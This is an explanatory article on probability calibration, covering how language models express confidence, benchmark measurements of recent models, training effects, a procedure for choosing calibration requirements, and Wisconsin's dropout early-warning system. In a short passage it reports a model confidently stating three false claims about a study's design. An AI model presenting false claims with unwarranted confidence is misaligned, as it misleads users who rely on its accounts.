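A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The product of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote is the probability of that exact wording. Suppose a model would write "Paris" 45% of the time and "It is Paris" 40% of the time. Neither wording reaches 50%, although at least 85% of its answers name Paris. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses the average instead of the product:

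c = (1/T) × Σ P(token i | question and earlier tokens),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. This needs no extra prompt and no repeated sampling, but it is not the probability of any event. If a ten-token sentence contains nine near-certain tokens and a year to which the model gave 20%, the average is 92%.

Such scores can still rank answers well. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that the average token log-probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, even for a model with a billion parameters.

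Asking the model for a number lets the prompt name the right event, such as "the probability that your answer is correct". It also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. But the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

Agreement among samples is the remaining common source. The software asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. A popular summary is semantic entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, where p_k is the share of answers with meaning k. It is 0 if all the answers agree and 0.90 if ten answers split six, three and one. Agreement estimates how likely the model is to give the same answer again, so it detects arbitrary guesses but not stable errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions. If a model repeats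 a misconception in all ten answers, its semantic entropy is 0 even though every answer is wrong.

Even two samples help a model decide when to decline. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent and declined if they were not. The percentages below are calculated from the scores the researchers published with and without a penalty for errors.

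| Model | Right and wrong, single answer | Right and wrong, with the check | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28% | 61%, 9% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44% | 42%, 14% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47% | 36%, 15% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30% | 34%, 20% | 55% → 63% |

For every model, the check removed far more wrong answers than right ones but lowered plain accuracy. A developer who competes on accuracy therefore has a reason not to use it.

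### Measurements on recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 to state their confidence in answers to 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each question had four options. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% has a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.1875.

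| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |

With 200 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of roughly 0.04, so the best models' ECEs are not far from what chance would produce. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than random guessing with confidence equal to the chance of being right. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same accuracy and ECE, but Opus had the better Brier score, so its confidence probably separated right answers from wrong ones a little better. Newer models were not always better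 calibrated. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worse than both of the Gemini 2.5 models tested.

Good results on short multiple-choice questions may not carry over to other work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on 41 questions, asked three times each, about a synthetic collection of financial documents. The models had either only the relevant documents or the whole collection. The table shows what would happen if two of the models answered only when they stated a confidence of at least 90%.

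| Model | Documents | Average confidence at 90% or more | Accuracy at 90% or more | Accuracy on all answers | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All | 98.4% | 81.4% | 78.9% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant only | 94.5% | 94.8% | 89.4% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5 | All | 93.5% | 88.9% | 80.5% | 69% |

(The last row leaves out a few answers without a stated confidence.) A cutoff of 90% would barely help GPT-5.6 Sol, which stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. Fable 5 could raise its accuracy by five to eight points by declining a fifth to a third of the questions. But its high-confidence answers became overconfident when it had to search the whole collection, so a cutoff chosen on the easy version would have led to lower accuracy than expected on the hard one.

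The sample is small, and the three attempts at each question are not independent. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, also found that his grading software marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", which makes the models look more overconfident than they are. When six companies' models had access to the whole collection, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a confidence of 80% or more. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about half.

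Calibration was far worse when the event was harder to foresee. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then attempt them. Of the 87 that were well posed and still open, it settled nine (10.3%), with proofs or counterexamples formalized in the proof checker Lean. Its average forecast was 61.7%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

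The forecasts were nevertheless useful for choosing problems. Their AUROC was 0.714, though with only nine successes the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The model settled four of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with a budget for 17 attempts would do well to follow the ranking, but the forecasts would badly mislead someone deciding whether a single attempt is worth its cost.

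The models also act overconfidently when told how they will be scored. In a further test, Kalai and colleagues told their four models how much credit they would get for declining, at levels equivalent to a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. The models declined more often as the equivalent penalty rose, but not often enough. With single answers, all four scored below zero at the two higher penalties, so declining every question would have scored better. A model that followed the threshold rule with calibrated confidence could not average less than zero.

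Even without instruction, a model declines to answer when its confidence falls below some threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) puts this threshold at about 38.6% for Google's Gemma 27B, which suits a user for whom a wrong answer does 0.63 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

### How training affects confidence

Pretraining fits a language model's token probabilities to a huge body of text. Post-training then adapts the model to its tasks, often by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In 2023 OpenAI compared GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. On such questions, the probability of the token "A" is also the probability of answer A. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but the final model was much less so.

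Newer open models have a similar defect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) examined versions of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 and found that their ECE was high despite strong discrimination because their probabilities were too extreme. As with the overconfident classifier, a developer with labeled data can correct this by moving the cutoff or rescaling the scores.

Someone who relies on a language model's answers needs calibrated probabilities that those answers are right. A pretrained model's text can be calibrated in a different sense, by matching the frequencies of its training text, and restoring that calibration would not be a good aim in itself. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model calibrated in this second sense must make errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20%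 of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but its output then no longer matches the training text.

Post-training can also teach a model to decline. The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer, so the best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one value of λ gives the model a single fixed threshold. An earlier method, TruthRL, set λ to 1, which is right only for users whose threshold is 50%. Another trained a separate model for each λ. The paper's method trains one model to follow the confidence target given in each request.

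*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* describes a method that needs no labelled answers. It scores each training question using the original model's token probabilities, then trains the model to write "I'm not sure" when the score is below a cutoff. Good discrimination is enough to pick out the doubtful questions, but without labels the developer can't tell what accuracy a given cutoff will produce.

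### Long answers that people act on

A biography or a report on a company contains many claims, and a single confidence score for the whole text gives the reader little information about any one of them. If a text makes 20 claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the whole text is free of errors is only 36%. Confidence of 95% in each claim and 36% in the whole text can therefore both be calibrated. A reader who will act on one claim needs the 95% figure, while an editor who must vouch for the whole text needs the 36% figure.

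The 95% is still an average over claims. Suppose 15 of the 20 are background facts that are always right, and the other five are dates and amounts that are right 80% of the time. An investor who acts on the amounts faces an error rate of 20%. Doctors who consult a model only about hard cases get less than the stated coverage for the same reason. The model's confidence should therefore be calibrated separately for each kind of claim that readers use.

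Long answers usually express confidence in words, such as "probably" or "I would guess". The calibration of these words depends on the reader as well as the model. An evaluator can ask people who have read the text how likely they think a claim is, and check whether their estimates are calibrated. Even if claims marked "probably" are true as often as the developer intended, the text can fail this test if readers take the word to mean something stronger.

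A model can also decline partially, by giving a less specific answer. If it has 30% confidence in a person's exact date of birth and 80% in the season, and the threshold is 75%, it should write "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues include such answers in behavioural calibration, which means giving the most useful response that is likely enough to be right. They also suggest judging open-ended answers by how many falsehoods they contain, since a biography with one wrong date is better than one with ten.

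Sánchez reports that Fable 5, while helping him prepare his paper, produced accurate tables of results and three false statements about the study's design, all in the same confident tone. The wording gave no sign of the errors, and he noticed them because he knew the design. This single incident doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it is one reason he wants every claim to come with a pointer to a document the reader can open and check.

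## How to choose which calibration to require

An investor who acts on one figure in a report and an editor who vouches for the whole report need different probabilities from the same language model. Anyone choosing a calibration requirement for a new model can therefore start with the decision the model will support and work out which kind of calibration that decision requires.

### Eight steps

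1. Name who acts on the forecast and what they can do, including what they would do without the model. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this last option. A housing agency with no risk scores, for example, would probably rank applicants by fixed categories of need, and the model has to do better than that.

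2. Write down the loss from each action under each outcome. Rough figures will do at first, because a choice between two actions depends only on a ratio. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, quote figures for colorectal cancer in which an undetected cancer loses 100, a detected one loses 11 and an unnecessary procedure loses 1. Finding a cancer therefore saves 89, and the threshold is 1/90, or 1.1%.

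3. Find what the loss depends on. If it is one probability, require the basic definition of calibration, at least around any known threshold. A list of probabilities calls for decision calibration, while a quantile or a set calls for coverage. If the user will simply help the highest-risk cases until the money runs out, only the order of the forecasts matters.

4. Name the population. People may consult the model about unusual cases, as doctors do with hard diagnoses. The forecast may also change what happens to people, as with statins, or who turns up, as with loans.

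5. Decide which groups need their own guarantee. An average over everyone can be enough for an insurer who pays for everyone's losses. A group needs a separate check if its members bear the errors themselves, or if they compete with another group for the same help.

6. Check that some obtainable data could show that the model fails the requirement. No data can do this for individual calibration. If there is no such test, choose a weaker requirement that has one, and state what it leaves out.

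7. Set the tolerance in units of loss. In the cost-loss model, a forecast that is off by d costs the user at most d × L, and only if the error changes the action. Suppose L is 100, the threshold is 5%, a fifth of cases are close enough to it to matter, and the user accepts an avoidable loss of 0.2 per case. Forecasts near the threshold can then be off by 0.2 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or one percentage point. Measuring a 5% event rate that precisely takes about 1,800 cases near the threshold, or 9,000 in all. A user with fewer cases has to accept a larger possible loss.

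8. Decide when to check again. A fixed date suits gradual changes, but a new camera or a new version of the model is a reason to check at once.

The table applies these steps to the eight decisions. It leaves out the tolerance, which depends on each user's own costs.

| Who acts, and how | Loss depends on | Population problem | Requirement | Can data test it? | Recheck after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
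| Doctor starts a statin or not | Untreated ten-year risk | Many patients start the drug later | Calibration for untreated risk from 3% to 10% | Only with a trial or assumptions about who starts | A change in statin use |
| Public plans around rain | One probability | Users and thresholds are unknown | Basic calibration at every forecast | Yes, if forecasts take few values | A new weather model |
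| Clinic removes, leaves or rechecks a lesion | Seven probabilities | Other clinics have different patients | Decision calibration for listed losses | Yes, with few actions | A new camera |
| Hospital books an operation or not | Chance that a bed is free by a cutoff | Bookings can hasten discharges | Calibration at the cutoffs in use | Yes, one cutoff at a time | New discharge rules |
| Bank holds capital | One quantile | Calm and turbulent markets differ | 99% coverage without clustered exceptions | Weakly, with 2.5 expected exceptions a year | Every trading day |
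| Doctor chooses from a prediction set | Whether the set contains the truth, and the harm if not | Doctors ask mainly about hard cases | Coverage on the cases they ask about | Yes, except for rare severe errors | A change in when doctors ask |
| Lender approves or refuses | Probability of default | Applicants select themselves | Calibration in many overlapping groups | For groups, but never for individuals | A change in who applies |
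| Language model answers or declines | Probability that the answer is right | Questions vary in difficulty | Good discrimination for a fixed cutoff; calibration by type of claim otherwise | Yes, with a few hundred checked answers per type | A new model or kind of question |

### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

Derr and colleagues' school example is the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched in 2012. It scored students from 0 to 100 using more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and school size. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compared the scores with the results of about 215,000 eighth-graders.

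The department set a cutoff of 78.5 and gave each score a margin of error, usually about 3 points. It labeled students high risk if their whole range was below the cutoff, low risk if it was above, and moderate risk otherwise.

| Label | Approximate scores | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Below 75.5 | 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 75.5 to 81.5 | 6% | 83% |
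| Low risk | Above 81.5 | 83% | Nearly 97% |

The people who decide which new ninth-graders to help first are mainly school counsellors. The department recommended, but did not require, starting with the high-risk group. The help, such as tutoring or counselling, varied between schools.

Perdomo and colleagues report that the department chose its cutoff of 78.5 to get a suitable number of students in each category, so the cutoff reflects how many students schools can help. The department does not appear to have derived it from a loss function. For a counsellor with a limited number of places, the loss depends on the order of the scores.

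DEWS ranks students fairly well, with a C statistic of 0.80. Its scores were consistently too low, but graduation rates rose with the score, so Perdomo and colleagues call the miscalibration "benign". It was a bigger problem for anyone who read scores as probabilities, which is how the official guide presents them. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page explains that a student with a score of 60 closely resembles earlier students of whom 60% graduated on time.

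Derr and colleagues reject the scores as probabilities but accept the three risk categories, because high-risk students graduated least often. Their test for the categories is lenient. If a label should mean that the group's graduation rate is in the stated range, the moderate label is wrong, because 83% of that group graduated, which is a low-risk rate.

The categories alone don't determine whether a model is decision calibrated, because different loss functions can lead to the same categories. Suppose a school helps students who score below 78.5, where the score is the predicted percentage chance of graduating. This cutoff is optimal if the school loses 21.5 for every student it helps and 100 for every dropout it doesn't help. It is also optimal if the school loses 21.5 only for each helped student who graduates and 78.5 for every dropout it doesn't help. Now suppose 80% of the students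 who score 60 graduate. Under the first loss function, the school correctly predicts that it will lose 21.5 for each of these students. Under the second, it expects to lose an average of 12.9 per student but loses 17.2.

The population a model is applied to may differ from the one it was trained on. The model for the eighth-graders of 2020–21 was trained on students who had been in eighth grade five to nine years earlier. The label can also change the outcome, since a high-risk student who gets effective help may graduate and make the forecast look too pessimistic. To measure this effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below each boundary between labels, who differ in little else. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and a moderate label instead of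 a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect.

Even the upper limits are small compared with some of the errors in the scores. About 80% of white students with a score of about 35 graduated, and successful help is unlikely to explain that 45-point gap.

The most serious failure appears in the check on groups. Among non-White students, a score of about 60 corresponded to an 80% graduation rate. A counsellor who starts with the lowest scores will therefore reach White students long before non-White students who are equally at risk. Students with disabilities and those who qualify for free or reduced-price lunches are at a similar disadvantage. Scores for these groups were closer to the true graduation rates than scores for other students, so these groups ranked too low on the list of students to help.

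A fair ranking doesn't need calibrated scores, but a given score must mean the same thing in every group. Write S for the score, G for the group and Y = 1 for graduating on time. The requirement is

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = h(s), for every score s and every group g,

where h is any increasing function. Group calibration is the special case in which h(s) equals the score as a probability. DEWS fails even the weaker condition.

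This is easy to test in a state with about 65,000 students in each grade, although it takes about five years to get the results for a class of eighth-graders. The effect of the help is much harder to measure because only 1,888 students were close enough to the high-risk boundary to use. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take about four times as many.

Because the wait is long, changes in the inputs are an important reason to recheck. In 2016–17, a change of state exam widened the margins of error in the preliminary scores, which moved more students into the moderate group. After schools closed in 2020, the system used sixth-grade test results for eighth-graders because there were no seventh-grade ones. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 while it considered which data tools schools needed.

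### Whether individual scores help

The tolerance for calibration error in DEWS should be measured by the number of students who fail to graduate because the system chose the wrong people to help. This raises the question of how much worse the schools would do without individual scores.

Perdomo and colleagues trained two models with the same method on about 160,000 students and tested them on another 40,000. One used information about the students as well as their schools and districts. The other used only school and district information, such as average maths scores and local incomes, so it gave everyone in the same environment the same forecast. Of the 11% of students with the lowest forecasts from the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the lowest 11% from the school-and-district model.

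They argue that this difference hardly matters. If help raises every student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it does equal good in both groups, provided few students are already almost certain to graduate. No student in the second group had an individual forecast above 85%. With 7,150 places a year, helping the students on either list would produce about 360 extra graduates.

This argument depends on how the help works. If it prevented one dropout in eight, instead of adding five points to every student's chance of graduating, the full model's list would produce about 350 extra graduates and the school-and-district list about 290. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between groups of students, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out such a difference. The students on the school-and-district list may instead have been easier to help, because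 they had better attendance and test scores.

Choosing by school can miss struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the students in the test had an individual forecast below 90% but were not on the school-and-district list. But a school-level forecast is simpler to build and explain, and it can guide spending on improvements such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school or district data gave equally reliable predictions in highly segregated Wisconsin, which slightly overstates the paper's result.

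The finding may not carry over to other places. In Wisconsin, five of more than 500 high schools account for 10% of dropouts, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to places as different as New York City. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) fitted a model to data from St. Louis and found that individual targeting was valuable there even though the city is highly segregated. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites a study of eviction prevention in which choosing individuals worked much better than choosing neighbourhoods.

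It would be sensible, then, to require that DEWS scores mean the same thing across groups and that students selected by score benefit more than those on a list based on school and district.

### When a model fails the requirement

If the developer knows the direction of the errors and has enough data, it is usually best to correct the forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues suggest multicalibration to address the differences between groups in DEWS. A user who knows only how large the errors could be can instead change how they act on the forecasts.

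Rothblum and Yona show how to move the threshold to minimise the worst-case regret, which is the most the user could have gained by choosing a different threshold. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile above a true risk of 5%, and any forecast may be off by up to eight percentage points. Suppose also that the loss from a wrong decision is the distance between the true risk and 5%. A patient with a forecast of 2% has a true risk between 0% and 10%. Treating this patient loses 5 points if the true risk is 0%, and not treating loses 5 points if it is 10%. At higher forecasts, not treating has the larger worst-case loss, so the threshold falls from 5% to 2%.

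The threshold moves only because a risk cannot be below zero. If forecasts are off by at most three points, a forecast of 5% means a true risk of 2% to 8%. Either mistake costs at most 3, and the threshold stays at 5%. For a threshold t in the lower half of the scale and a maximum error α of up to 50 points, the new threshold is

- t, if t is at least α;
- 2t − α, if t is between α/2 and α;
- 0, if t is at most α/2.

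The rule for high thresholds is symmetric. If the user knows only an upper limit on the average error (the ECE), the rule is more cautious, because a few patients might account for most of the error. With an ECE of up to eight points and a 5% threshold, the rule is to treat almost everyone.

Rothblum and Yona tested their rule on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The rule helped when the model had few training cases, but with more training data, allowing for a large error did more harm than good. The model was poorly calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, and at some thresholds using it was worse than using no model. Allowing for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.2 removed nearly all of this harm.

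Correcting a known error is better than relying on the rule. DEWS's cutoff corresponds to a 21.5% chance of not graduating on time. If that were the right threshold, allowing for errors of 45 points would lower it to zero, and schools would have to help everyone. The rule assumes that errors can be in either direction, but the DEWS scores are known to be too pessimistic.

Another user may know that the forecasts are right on average within certain ranges, or bins, which a developer can achieve by correcting forecasts one bin at a time. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) derives the minimax rule for this user, which gives the best result in the worst case that the guarantee allows. The rule is to treat every forecast in a bin as if it equalled the bin's average.

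For example, a bin with a true average risk of 4% might contain two equally common forecasts, 1% and 7%. The treatment threshold is again 5%, so treating someone with a true risk of q% gains q − 5. If the forecasts are right, treating the patients with a 7% forecast gains 2 for each of them, or 1 per patient in the bin. But the guarantee would also hold if these patients had a true risk of 0% and the others had 8%. Treating the 7% group would then lose 2.5 per patient in the bin. The cautious user acts on the average of 4% and treats nobody, so the gain is certain to be zero.

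Decision calibration makes this caution unnecessary. In the example, it requires the average forecast to be right both for patients with forecasts above 5% and for those below. The group with 7% forecasts then has an actual risk of 7%, so the user should treat them. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite number of actions if the user wants the best average result. Once the average forecast is right among the cases that lead to each action, the minimax rule is to act on the forecast at face value, and stricter calibration does not change that rule.

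The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Rothblum and Yona's rule is to treat when the forecast is 4% and the allowance for errors is eight percentage points, while Kiyani and colleagues' rule is not to treat when the bin average is 4%. The bin average rules out the possibility that everyone in the bin has a risk of 12%, which is the main reason to treat under Rothblum and Yona's rule. The papers also define the worst case differently, since Rothblum and Yona measure regret and Kiyani and colleagues measure the result itself.

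Kiyani and colleagues tested a version of their approach on staffing for a bike-sharing service and on housing investment. It relied on errors being uncorrelated with the forecasts, a weak guarantee that standard training provides automatically. For bike sharing, the cautious rule lowered average utility from 0.474 to 0.463 on ordinary data, but raised it from 0.393 to 0.412 under the conditions that were worst for a user who took the forecasts at face value. For housing, it lowered utility by about 4% in ordinary conditions and raised it by about 7% in bad ones.

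### What published guidance asks for

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022) is the closest existing match to the procedure above. A consortium of more than 70 experts designed its flowchart for choosing metrics for medical and biological images. Users first describe their problem in a "fingerprint", which includes whether some mistakes are worse than others and whether the test data have the same mix of classes as the target population. If some mistakes are worse than others, the flowchart can lead users to net benefit or expected cost as a metric.

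Calibration is an opt-in branch of the framework. The consortium originally planned to leave it out but added it because so many researchers requested it. The framework's description of calibration, that scores should represent the true likelihood of events, is general enough to fit several of the definitions for multiple classes. The framework covers only categorical outcomes, so it does not apply to the length of a hospital stay or the size of a trading loss.

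Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, catalogues 82 metrics and separates confidence, class-wise and full multiclass calibration. He warns that a lack of full multiclass calibration could matter for safety when the right action depends on an unlikely but severe outcome, such as a 5% chance of melanoma. He compares the metrics' strengths and weaknesses but groups them by how they are calculated, so readers still have to work out which one suits a decision. He also uses "top-label calibration" to mean confidence calibration, although other researchers use the term for a stricter condition.

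*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) bases its recommendations on the application. For probabilities that support decisions or communicate risk, it recommends the Brier score or log loss, along with the calibration slope and intercept, a reliability diagram, and the ECE with its bins. This is a reasonable default when users' thresholds are unknown. When there is a single known threshold, however, all of these can look good even if the forecasts are wrong near that threshold. The guide does require every result to include the threshold and the target population's event rate, and for screening it suggests reporting the cost at the threshold.

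There is less guidance for models that predict only a summary of the outcome, such as its median. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) describes the choice of a suitable error measure for these models as an open question.

Official and reporting standards are less specific. Researchers following TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, state and justify their performance measures, with discrimination, calibration and clinical utility listed as examples. They also report results in key subgroups. The checklist doesn't specify which kind of calibration to use, so researchers could satisfy it with a calibration plot for risk under current treatment when the decision depends on untreated risk.

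Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their providers to declare the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not mention calibration, so a lender that needs a forecast default risk of 20% to mean that 20% of its own applicants with that forecast will default should write that requirement into its contract with the provider.
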